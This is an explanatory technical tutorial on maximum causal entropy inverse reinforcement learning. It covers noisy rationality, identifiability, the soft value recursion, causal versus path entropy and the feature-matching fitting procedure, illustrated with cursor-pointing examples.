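# Maximum causal entropy models of human choice, and how they fail when users adapt to the system

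## What is inferred when a goal is read from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a person's goal from their actions. In a typical case, a user moves a cursor towards one of several icons, and the computer has to infer which one from the movements. If it can guess early, it can make the likely icon easier to hit. *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell, 2012) makes such guesses by treating past pointing movements as approximate solutions to a control problem and learning from them how people move towards a target. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot that helps a user reach a goal while still estimating, from the user's inputs so far, which goal that is.

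Guessing a person's goal from their behaviour requires an assumption about how people choose. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), the most popular assumption is the maximum causal entropy model, which covers whole sequences of choices. The model builds on a simpler rule for a single choice.

### States, actions and rewards

A task like this one is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each moment the task is in some *state*, here the position of the cursor, and the user picks an *action*, such as a push to the left or right. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A push to the right always moves the cursor one cell to the right with a good mouse, but with a worn one it might do so 95 times in 100 and otherwise do nothing. "Markov" means that the next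 state depends only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. A *policy* describes how the user behaves by giving the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* represents what the user wants by scoring states and actions. Here it could give 1 for reaching the intended icon and 0 for everything else.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once more for each step of delay, so that the user's total, the return, is

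$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the icon is three cells to the right and γ is 0.9. Going straight there earns the reward on the third move, for a return of 0.9², or 0.81. A user who first steps left needs five moves and gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. These returns are the *values* of moving right and moving left from the starting cell. The value of an action is the expected return from taking it and then doing as well as possible. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest value.

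Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and computes a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions a person took in them, and looks for the reward function that explains them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell first stated the problem formally for Markov decision processes in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

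### Many rewards fit the same actions

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an observer who sees a policy that came from an unknown reward function, under certain dynamics and a discount factor, and has to find a reward function as close as possible to the original. To do this, the observer needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how rewards turn into actions. The simplest model assumes that the person acts optimally.

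Even a perfect person, observed in every state, does not give the reward away. Ng and Russell proved that a policy π is optimal for a list of state rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, $P_a$ is the table for someone who always takes action a, and $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ lists the value of each state under the policy. The condition means that there is no state in which switching to another action would lead, on average, to states of higher value. The inequalities are linear, so the rewards that satisfy them fill a region, which always includes R = 0. If every reward is zero, all actions are equally good and any behaviour is optimal.

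Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three reasons why behaviour can fit more than one reward. First, a reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, so no observation can rule it out. Second, shifting or rescaling rewards doesn't change the agent's choices. This is harmless, and rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The third reason, too little evidence, is the serious one. In their example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a cell x. Only x may be rewarding, or another cell, y, may have a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. The agent's moves are the same in both cases. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the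 agent heads for y, which shows that y is rewarding too.

Amin and Singh also measured how inaccurate rewards inferred from a single environment can be. They simulated agents on 10-by-10 grids in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They then applied Ng and Russell's method of picking one reward out of the region to 100 random mazes, with a range of settings. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some cell's value by more than 5.

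Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless if the reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. That guarantee no longer holds once the environment changes.

### One mistake is enough

Many goals can explain a flawless demonstration, but if the user is assumed to act optimally, a flawed one can rule out every useful explanation. Suppose the cursor starts between icon A on the left and icon B on the right. The user moves one cell left, stops short of A, then turns round and goes all the way to B. No positive reward for reaching A, B or both, in any proportion, makes all of those moves optimal. If turning back was the best move, then the first step wasted two moves, and discounting reduces the value of a reward that arrives later. Assuming optimality therefore rules out the explanation that the user wants B,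 which any onlooker would have reached, but still allows the explanation that the user wants nothing, because every move is then equally good.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) identify a practical weakness of earlier methods in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Often, no single reward function makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The person may have made a mistake, or the model may leave out something the person was responding to. The paper's data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, and some of their turns were probably not optimal.

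### Noisy rationality

The remedy is to allow mistakes but to make them less likely the more they cost. *Noisy rationality* is the assumption that people choose at random, with better options more likely. In its standard form the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value):

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b))}$$

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly choices favour better actions. If two actions differ in value by 1, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β) to 1.

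| β | Odds for the better option | Probability of the better option | Probability of the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

One reason to use an exponential, rather than some other curve that rises with value, comes from *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice whose outcome is certain has 0. The three rows of the table have entropies of 1, 0.84 and 0.06 bits.

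Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, consider a person who on average falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount, with a larger shortfall corresponding to a smaller β. Of the many patterns of choice with that average, the exponential rule has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least about the person beyond how well they do. This gives an observer who knows nothing else a reason to adopt the rule, but it is not evidence that people's errors follow it.

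Under this rule, a single twitch away from an icon no longer rules it out as the goal. Suppose that A and B are equally likely beforehand, that in every cell the step towards the wanted icon is worth 1 more than the step away, and that β is 1. The user makes one step left, towards A, and four steps right, towards B. The left step cancels one of the right steps, leaving three, so the odds for B are exp(3) to 1, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the movements under that goal and compares the results. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, apply it to unfinished reaching movements. They fitted the reward to make the true goal probable, whereas earlier work had fitted it to make the movement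 probable. Their method gave the true goal as high a probability halfway along the path as the earlier method did at 70% of the way.

### What β does to the inference

Jeon and colleagues show that as β grows without limit, each choice turns back into a hard constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as every other. A single mistake can then rule out the true reward again. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that after one suboptimal choice the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the table, when two options differ by 1, the wrong pick has a probability of 27% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. At β = 10 it is about 0.005%, so an observer who assumes that value will favour almost any other explanation over the user having wanted B and made a mistake.

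Assuming too low a β does less harm than assuming too high a one. If the person in fact chooses perfectly, the true reward stays among the best explanations whatever β the observer assumes, though a low β leaves the observer less sure of it. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when in doubt. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this advice: with few demonstrations, its method did best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. Measuring β is better still. In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from 20 responses to rewards they already knew. For very noisy simulated people, this beat the common default of β = 1 and did nearly as well as using the true β.

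Because β and the reward enter the rule only as a product, doubling β has exactly the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to treat a person with an unexpected β as a person with a rescaled reward. Rescaling only changes the reward's unit, so a wrong β is harmless as long as the rescaled reward is among the candidates. Ghosal and colleagues used a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards, which may not have included the rescaled one, and this is probably part of why β mattered so much in their results.

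### What the noise gives away

Mistakes make a user's behaviour more informative about their goal. A user who always takes the better of two routes shows only which is better. A noisily rational user who takes it 73% of the time also shows how much better it is, because the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable under each behavioural model. Fewer remain indistinguishable under noisy rationality than under perfect behaviour.

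Many reward functions can still explain the same behaviour under the maximum causal entropy model. With 100 cells and four possible moves in each, the reward function has 400 numbers, but the policy supplies only 300 independent probabilities, because the four in each cell must add up to 1. Cao and colleagues prove, for the sequential form of the model, that the missing 100 numbers are the values of the states. For any choice of values, some reward function produces both those values and the observed policy, so the observer cannot tell whether the user likes a cell for its own sake or for where it leads. Observing the same person under sufficiently different dynamics, or with a different discount factor, determines the reward up to a constant.

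All of this precision comes from the assumed shape of the noise. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of error in choices between pairs of trajectories would not reveal the size of a preference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the assumption, with a fixed β, as the standard account of human choice when developers train language models on people's preferences between answers.

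### When the system changes the behaviour

So far, the dynamics have been fixed and known to both the user and the observer. When someone controls a cursor, the dynamics include the *interface*, which maps the user's commands to the machine's actions. If the mapping changes, the same goal leads to different hand movements. *Human Motor Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Tasks* (2024) models people who control a cursor by moving their finger joints. Until they learn how their movements affect the cursor, those movements depend on their current estimate of the mapping as well as on the target.

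This problem is related to the Lucas critique in economics. Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so patterns observed under the old policy can mislead under the new one. Cao and colleagues take this as a reason to infer rewards instead of copying actions, since goals should persist through changes that alter habits. This works if the observer has a correct model of the dynamics under which the behaviour was recorded. Skalse and Abate find that even slightly wrong dynamics, or a slightly wrong discount factor, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

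We cannot rely on β to absorb the difference either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that noisy rationality describes an inability to optimise the true reward, not a process of learning. To represent a learner, the paper has to add an estimate of the reward that improves over time. Other users adapt only partly to a system, or change their behaviour to influence it. What does the inference yield if a person behaves differently because of the system that is watching or serving them?

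## How does the maximum causal entropy model predict choices?

Noisy rationality turns the value of each action into a probability, so the observer must first work out those values. So far, the value of an action has meant what the user would earn by acting perfectly from the next moment on, which is an odd assumption about someone who makes mistakes. If a user pushes the cursor the wrong way one time in four, getting close to an icon is worth less to them than to a perfect user, because their next push may also go wrong.

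The maximum causal entropy model uses a value that allows for this later randomness. It starts from a statistical rule rather than a theory of error. The rule selects the most random policy among those that match certain averages in the recorded behaviour. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced the rule and derived the resulting policy.

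### Each action may depend only on the past

A recording of a session contains a sequence of states, S₁ to S_T, and a sequence of actions, A₁ to A_T. An observer can ask for the probability of the actions given the states in two ways. Ordinary conditional probability considers each action in the light of the whole recording, including states that came later. *Causal conditioning* stops at the present:

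$$P(A^T \,\|\, S^T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(A_t \mid S_{1:t},\, A_{1:t-1})$$

The double bar marks the causal version, and $S_{1:t}$ stands for the states up to and including time t. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the actions, each conditioned only on what had happened by the time the person acted.

The two versions can give very different predictions. With a reliable mouse, if the cursor next appears one cell to the right, the user must have pushed right. The whole recording therefore determines every push except the last, while the past alone leaves each push uncertain. With a worn mouse that sometimes ignores a push, the user can't know beforehand whether a push will work, so a model of the user's choice shouldn't use that information either.

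*Causal entropy* is the average unpredictability of the actions under causal conditioning:

$$H(A^T \,\|\, S^T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(A_t \mid S_{1:t},\, A_{1:t-1})\Big]$$

Causal entropy adds up, step by step, how uncertain the next action is to someone who has seen everything so far. It is never smaller than the ordinary conditional entropy, because also knowing the future cannot increase uncertainty. In a Markov decision process, where only the current state matters, each term simplifies to −log π_t(a | s), where π_t is the policy at time t.

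### Matching the averages

The most random policy would ignore the icons and push in every direction equally often. To reflect a real person's behaviour, the model uses *features*, which are numbers that describe what happens at each step. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 study of taxi drivers used 22 features, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. For a cursor, the features might be arriving at icon A, arriving at icon B and the distance travelled. The observer adds up each feature over a demonstration and averages the totals over all demonstrations. The model's policy has to produce the same averages.

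Abbeel and Ng pointed out in 2004 that this requirement lets the observer match the person's performance without knowing what the person wants, provided the person's reward is a weighted sum of the features. Any policy with the same average feature counts then earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

Matching the counts does not settle how the person behaves, though. Ziebart and colleagues note that usually no optimal policy produces the counts of a real demonstrator, while many random policies do. To choose among these, they take the one with the highest entropy. This is the principle that already favoured the exponential rule for single choices, and the physicist Edwin Jaynes put it forward in 1957. Writing φ(s, a) for the list of features and f̃ for the observed average totals, the problem is

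$$\max_{\pi}\; H(A^T \,\|\, S^T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi(S_t, A_t)\Big] = \tilde f .$$

The probabilities in each state must also add up to 1. The dynamics are given, so only the policy is left to choose.

### Where the reward comes from

So far, the problem contains no reward function. It appears when one solves the problem with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique that replaces a strict constraint with a price for breaking it. Each feature k gets a price θ_k per unit of mismatch, and the quantity to maximise becomes

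$$\Lambda(\pi, \theta) = H(A^T \,\|\, S^T) + \theta \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \phi(S_t, A_t)\Big] - \tilde f\Big).$$

The observed totals f̃ do not depend on the policy, so for fixed prices they make no difference to which policy is best. Without them, what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \big(\theta \cdot \phi(S_t, A_t) - \log \pi_t(A_t \mid S_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first term, θ · φ, acts as the reward in an ordinary planning problem, and the second is a bonus for being unpredictable. The most random policy with the right averages is therefore also the best policy for someone who receives both the reward and the bonus at every step. An observer recovers a goal from demonstrations by finding the weights θ that make this policy reproduce the observed counts.

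The derivation doesn't assume that the person wants anything. It introduces the Lagrange multipliers to enforce a constraint, and calling them a reward is an interpretation. Gleave and Toyer call this interpretation "(somewhat) justified" because the resulting equations resemble those of ordinary planning.

### The soft recursion

Working backwards from the last step gives the policy. At that step, each action a in state s gives a reward of r(a) = θ · φ(s, a). The policy π assigns the actions probabilities that add up to 1 and maximise the sum of π(a) × (r(a) − log π(a)). At the maximum, moving a small amount of probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so r(a) − log π(a) has the same value, V, for every action. Then π(a) = exp(r(a) − V), and because the probabilities add up to 1, V = log Σ exp(r(a)). V is also the highest expected total that the user can reach from this state,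 counting the bonus for randomness.

One step earlier, an action pays its own reward and leads to a new state, from which the highest total is already known. The same calculation applies, with that extra amount added to the reward. Repeating this back to the start gives the model's three equations:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

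$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big)$$

*Soft Q*, in the first equation, is the value of an action. It equals the immediate reward plus the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probability under the dynamics. At the last step, it equals the reward alone. In a task with discounting, γ multiplies the second term, which discounts later entropy at the same rate as later rewards.

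*Soft value*, in the second equation, is the worth of a state. Replacing the log-sum-exp with a plain maximum would give value iteration, the classic algorithm for computing optimal policies. The log-sum-exp is close to the maximum when one action is far better than the rest. When several actions have similar soft Q values, it exceeds the highest of them by up to the logarithm of the number of actions. The log-sum-exp equals the expected soft Q of the user's random choice plus the entropy of that choice.

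The third equation is the noisy rationality rule again, with soft Q as the value. Subtracting V only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the cursor is two cells to the left of icon B and the user has exactly two moves. Arriving at B earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward. The calculation below assumes a good mouse.

| Position | Soft Q of right | Soft Q of left | Soft value | Probability of right |
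|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell from B, one move left | 1 | 0 | 1.31 | 73.1% |
| Three cells from B, one move left | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Two cells from B, two moves left | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 65.0% |

In the top row, the soft value of 1.31 is the sum of an expected reward of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.58. In the middle row, the user cannot reach B, so the soft value of 0.69 is all entropy (the logarithm of 2). These soft values become the soft Q-values of the first move in the bottom row. If the observer assumed a perfect second move, the predicted probability that the first push goes right would be 73.1%. Under the model it is 65.0%, because a user one cell from B may still push the wrong way. With the worn mouse, which ignores one in 20 pushes to the right, it drops to 63.5%.

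The equations omit β because it would only rescale the reward, as it does for single choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives the entropy a separate weight α, which corresponds to 1/β.

For the derivation to hold, Ziebart and colleagues require that some policy can produce the observed counts and that every action has a positive probability. If all the recorded users reached B every time, no finite reward for B would match that average exactly, because the model always leaves some chance of not reaching B. Ziebart and colleagues suggest letting the model's counts differ slightly from the observed ones.

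In a *convex* problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Ziebart and colleagues treat the maximum causal entropy problem as convex, whereas Gleave and Toyer write that in general it is not. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2024) provides what is needed to reconcile the two claims. The problem is convex in the causally conditioned probability of the whole action sequence, but not in the separate action probabilities, because the expected counts multiply probabilities from different steps.

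In a task with no fixed end, the probability of an endless sequence of actions is a product of infinitely many numbers, so it can't be used. Anahtarci and colleagues therefore define a discounted entropy directly on the policy and solve for how often each state-action pair occurs, which makes the problem convex again. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) does the same without discounting, using the average entropy per step.

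### Why the entropy must be causal

The 2010 model corrects one that Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, which maximises the entropy of whole paths instead of actions. When every action's outcome is certain, the 2008 model makes the probability of a path proportional to exp(reward of the path). The two-move example has four paths. The one that reaches B has weight e, or 2.72, and the other three have weight 1. The two paths that begin with a push to the right have 3.72 of the total weight of 5.72, so the probability of pushing right first is 65.0%, as before. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two models always agree when outcomes are certain.

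When outcomes are random, a path depends on chance as well as on the person's choices. The entropy of the whole path is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the dynamics, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Bonus entropy doesn't measure how unpredictable the person is, but a policy can raise it by seeking out unpredictable situations.

For example, a person might choose between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 1, so the causal model gives both a soft Q of 1 and predicts a 50/50 choice. If the bonus covered the entropy of the whole path, the random outcome would add log 2 to the risky action's value, and the predicted odds would be 2 to 1 for the risky action.

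The 2008 paper instead used an approximation for random dynamics, which multiplies exp(reward) for each path by the probability of the outcomes along it. The paper argued that this is reasonable if randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Under this approximation, the safe action has weight e¹, or 2.72. The risky one has weight 0.5e⁰ + 0.5e², or 4.19, so its predicted share is 4.19 out of 6.91, about 61%.

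The error arises because the approximation exponentiates the rewards before averaging them, whereas the causal model averages them first. Exponentiating first inflates the good outcome far more than it shrinks the bad one. In effect, the approximation treats the outcome as partly under the person's control. It assigns 88% of the risky action's weight to the path where the person wins the gamble, although the coin is fair. Ziebart and colleagues describe this as an agent "paying" a penalty, the logarithm of an outcome's probability, to ignore the world's randomness. For a coin toss, that penalty is only log 2, however large the prize.

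Higher stakes make the distortion worse. If the safe action has a reward of 5 and the risky one has a reward of 0 or 10, the approximation gives the risky action a probability of 98.7%, while the causal model still gives it 50%.

Large losses also have little effect, because no outcome can have a weight below zero. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an example they simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a sure route of two moves. It can also try a one-move shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. Yet the approximation favours it when the discount factor γ is low enough, because the sure route's reward comes one move later. If each reward counts once, on arrival, the threshold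 is about 0.31.

An observer who uses the approximation to infer a person's goal from their choices makes the opposite error. If the person takes the safe and the risky action equally often, they appear to value the gamble at less than its average payoff.

Ziebart and colleagues also tested the difference in a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own preferences about sharing a cell with the others. An attempted move succeeded with a probability between 20% and 100%, depending on the agent. The models learned from five recordings of 40 steps and predicted the moves in a sixth. Across six such games, the causal model consistently gave the actual moves higher probability than a model that averages over future states in the non-causal way. The agents were programs following near-optimal plans, so the result supports the causal model's treatment of random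 outcomes but is weak evidence about how people choose.

Anahtarci and colleagues list several later papers that still give the old formula, "dynamics times exp(reward)", as the causal model's path distribution. The reward in that formula should be replaced with the soft Q-value minus the soft value of each state, so that the action probabilities in each state sum to one.

### Three equally good routes

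The causal model also differs from Boltzmann rationality, the simpler rule that the previous section applied to single choices. Boltzmann rationality puts the *optimal* Q-value into the exponential, and many inverse reinforcement learning methods use it for sequences too.

Ziebart and colleagues compare the two ideas on a small road map. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. At A, the driver either takes route 3 or enters a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. Under the Boltzmann rule, both options at A have the same optimal value, so the driver chooses each with 50% probability. The two branches of the fork are also equally likely, so routes 1 and 2 end up with 25% each and route 3 with 50%.

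The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The fork has two equally good continuations, so its soft value is higher than that of a single road by log 2. The driver therefore takes the forking road with odds of 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds, which is split equally between the two branches.

Ziebart and colleagues regard the Boltzmann result as a defect, known in the study of sequence models as label bias. The model compares each route only with the alternatives at the same junction, so the layout of the junctions changes the prediction even if the routes are equally good. The prediction for the journey from A to B can differ from the one for the journey back, and the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

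On the taxi data, the maximum entropy model did somewhat better than the Boltzmann rule. For 7,403 trips not used to fit the model, its most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance actually driven, against 77.3% for the Boltzmann rule. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of the trips, against 50.4%. It also gave the drivers' actual routes a higher average log-probability, −6.85 against −7.91, though part of this gap may arise because the maximum entropy model spread its probability over only a limited set of reasonably good routes. The road network had no random outcomes, so the comparison tested how to divide probability between routes, not the difference between causal and path entropy.

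The bonus for having options can also produce strange predictions. Suppose one button ends a task with a reward of 5, and another opens a menu of ten items worth 4 each. With β at 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the user presses the first button 73% of the time. The causal model values the menu at 4 + log 10, or about 6.3, so it predicts that the user opens the menu 79% of the time, even though every item in it is worth less than 5. That prediction is hard to believe if the ten items are all the same to the user.

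*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) illustrates this objection with three equally good routes, two of which share a long first stretch and separate only near the end. As the separate parts shrink towards nothing, a traveller would stop seeing those two routes as distinct, so one would expect the third route to get half the trips and the overlapping routes a quarter each. The causal model still gives each route a third. The Boltzmann rule gives the sensible split on this map because of the same property that the 2008 paper counted against it.

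Their solution gives every state its own exponent μ, which scales the bonus for choice. A fork with two equal branches then adds μ log 2. Setting μ to 1 everywhere restores the standard model, and letting it approach 0 at the fork gives the half-and-quarters split. On taxi routes and in a grid world, Mai and colleagues found that this version recovered rewards and routes better than the standard one. However, the observer has to describe or learn how much the options at each state overlap. The simpler rules don't use this information, so they treat ten real alternatives the same as one alternative listed ten times.

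### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Ziebart and colleagues justify using the most random policy, even though it can make such odd predictions, with a theorem about prediction under uncertainty. The theorem measures the quality of a forecast by its *log-loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. The loss is 0 bits for an event that the forecaster thought certain and 2 bits for one given a probability of one quarter.

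The theorem describes a game. The forecaster announces a policy π̂. An opponent, who knows the forecast, then picks the person's true policy π̃ so as to make the loss as large as possible. The opponent has one restriction: π̃ must produce the observed feature counts under the known dynamics. If Ξ is the set of all such policies, then

$$\min_{\hat\pi}\, \max_{\tilde\pi \in \Xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[-\sum_{t} \log \hat\pi(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1})\Big] = \max_{\tilde\pi \in \Xi} H_{\tilde\pi}(A^T \,\|\, S^T),$$

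and the forecaster's best choice is the maximum causal entropy policy. Its worst-case loss is smaller than that of any other forecast.

The soft recursion shows why. When a person takes an action, the loss of the model's forecast is V_t − Q_t. Soft Q contains the next state's soft value, so when the losses are summed over all steps, the intermediate values cancel on average, leaving the soft value of the starting state minus the total reward θ · f̃. Every policy in Ξ has the same f̃, so the forecast has the same expected loss against all of them, and the opponent cannot raise that loss by choosing among them. Any other forecast would do worse when the person follows the maximum causal entropy policy, because the best forecast of any policy is that policy itself.

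In Markov games, several agents act in turn or together. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, gives an equivalent description of the model in terms of gambling. A gambler who bets repeatedly on what the agents will do, and wants their money to grow as fast as possible in the worst case, should bet according to the maximum causal entropy probabilities.

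The two-move example shows how little the theorem assumes about the person. Suppose the observer knows only that users reach B in 47.5% of trials. The model in the table, with a reward of 1 for B, matches this average. Its expected loss is 1.83 bits per trial, compared with 2 bits for guessing at random among the four paths. Now take a user who reaches B in 47.5% of trials and pushes left twice in all the others. This is a consistent habit rather than random noise, and perhaps the user sometimes wants something on the left. The model gives 35% of its probability to two paths this user never takes, but its expected loss is still 1.83 bits, as the theorem guarantees. A forecaster who knew the habit would have an expected loss of only 1 bit.

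The guarantee therefore covers the forecaster's losses, not how people make mistakes. Where the averages don't determine a person's behavior, the model assumes randomness, even if the person is not random at all. Anahtarci and colleagues give an example from a simulated malware outbreak, in which each computer's owner decides whether to repair it as the infection gets worse. In their ten-level version, the demonstrator always made the same decision at a given level of infection. The recovered policy was close to this at most levels, but near the point where repair became worthwhile it made the decision random, with repair probabilities of 13% at one level and 82% at the next. Anahtarci and colleagues add that two policies with the same feature counts can differ much more than this, depending on which features the observer records.

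The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are known. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the general task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Usually the person is the unknown process and the machine is the known one. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Chen and Ziebart) reverses these roles and estimates a machine's response to a known control policy. If the observer assumes the user has a good mouse when it is actually worn, the observer calculates the wrong set Ξ. The true policy may then lie outside that set, and the bound on the loss no longer applies.

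## How is a goal recovered from demonstrations?

The soft recursion turns a set of reward weights into a policy. An observer usually has only demonstrations and must infer the weights. The standard method is to guess the weights, calculate how a person with those weights would behave, compare that behavior with the demonstrations, and correct the guess.

### The fitting loop

In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues split the calculation into two passes. The *backward pass* is the soft recursion itself, which runs from the last step to the first and gives the policy. The *forward pass* starts from the probabilities of the starting states. It follows the policy and the dynamics to find how often the person should take each action in each state:

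$$D_1(s,a) = P(s)\,\pi_1(a \mid s)$$

$$D_{t+1}(s',a') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi_{t+1}(a' \mid s')$$

Multiplying these frequencies by the features and adding them up gives the feature counts that the model expects. The observer then moves the weights a small step, of size η, in the direction of the mismatch:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\Big(\tilde f - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \phi(S_t, A_t)\Big]\Big)$$

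The fitting procedure raises a feature's weight if the feature is more common in the recordings than in the model's predictions, and lowers it if the feature is less common. It repeats these adjustments until the counts agree.

In the two-move cursor example, a weight of zero on reaching icon B makes the two possible pushes equally likely at each move. The forward pass then predicts that half the users will be one cell from B after the first move and a quarter will be at B after the second. If 47.5% of recorded users reached B, the mismatch is 0.225, so the weight rises. The weight settles at 1, the reward that produced the 47.5%.

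The two passes avoid listing every path. With four possible moves per step, a 20-step task has more than a trillion paths, but each pass visits every state only once per step.

Gleave and Toyer prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the mismatch is also the gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood. The weights that match the counts therefore make the recorded actions most probable. The problem is convex in the weights, so the loop cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The proof assumes that random outcomes occur in the recordings as often as the dynamics predict. In a short recording, a worn mouse might fail to register more pushes than usual, and matching the counts would then understate how much the user wanted B.

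### Choosing A over B

The smallest possible case has one step and two options. A person picks A over B 80% of the time, and the only feature is 1 for A and 0 for B. At a weight of zero the model predicts A half the time, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a step size of 1, the weight moves to 0.3, where the model predicts A 57% of the time and the gradient has shrunk to 0.23. The weight keeps rising, by less each time, towards the value at which the prediction is right:

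$$\frac{e^{\theta}}{e^{\theta} + 1} = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

Eight choices of A out of ten give the same weight as 800 out of 1,000, but the standard error is about 0.8 in the small sample and 0.08 in the large one.

If the person always picks A, the gradient is 1 minus the predicted probability of A, which is positive for every finite weight. At a weight of 5, the model already predicts A 99.3% of the time, but the gradient is still 0.007. The weight therefore keeps growing, and its final value depends only on when the computer stops. Ten choices of A in a row are weak evidence for an infinite preference, because someone who picks A 80% of the time will produce such a run about one time in nine.

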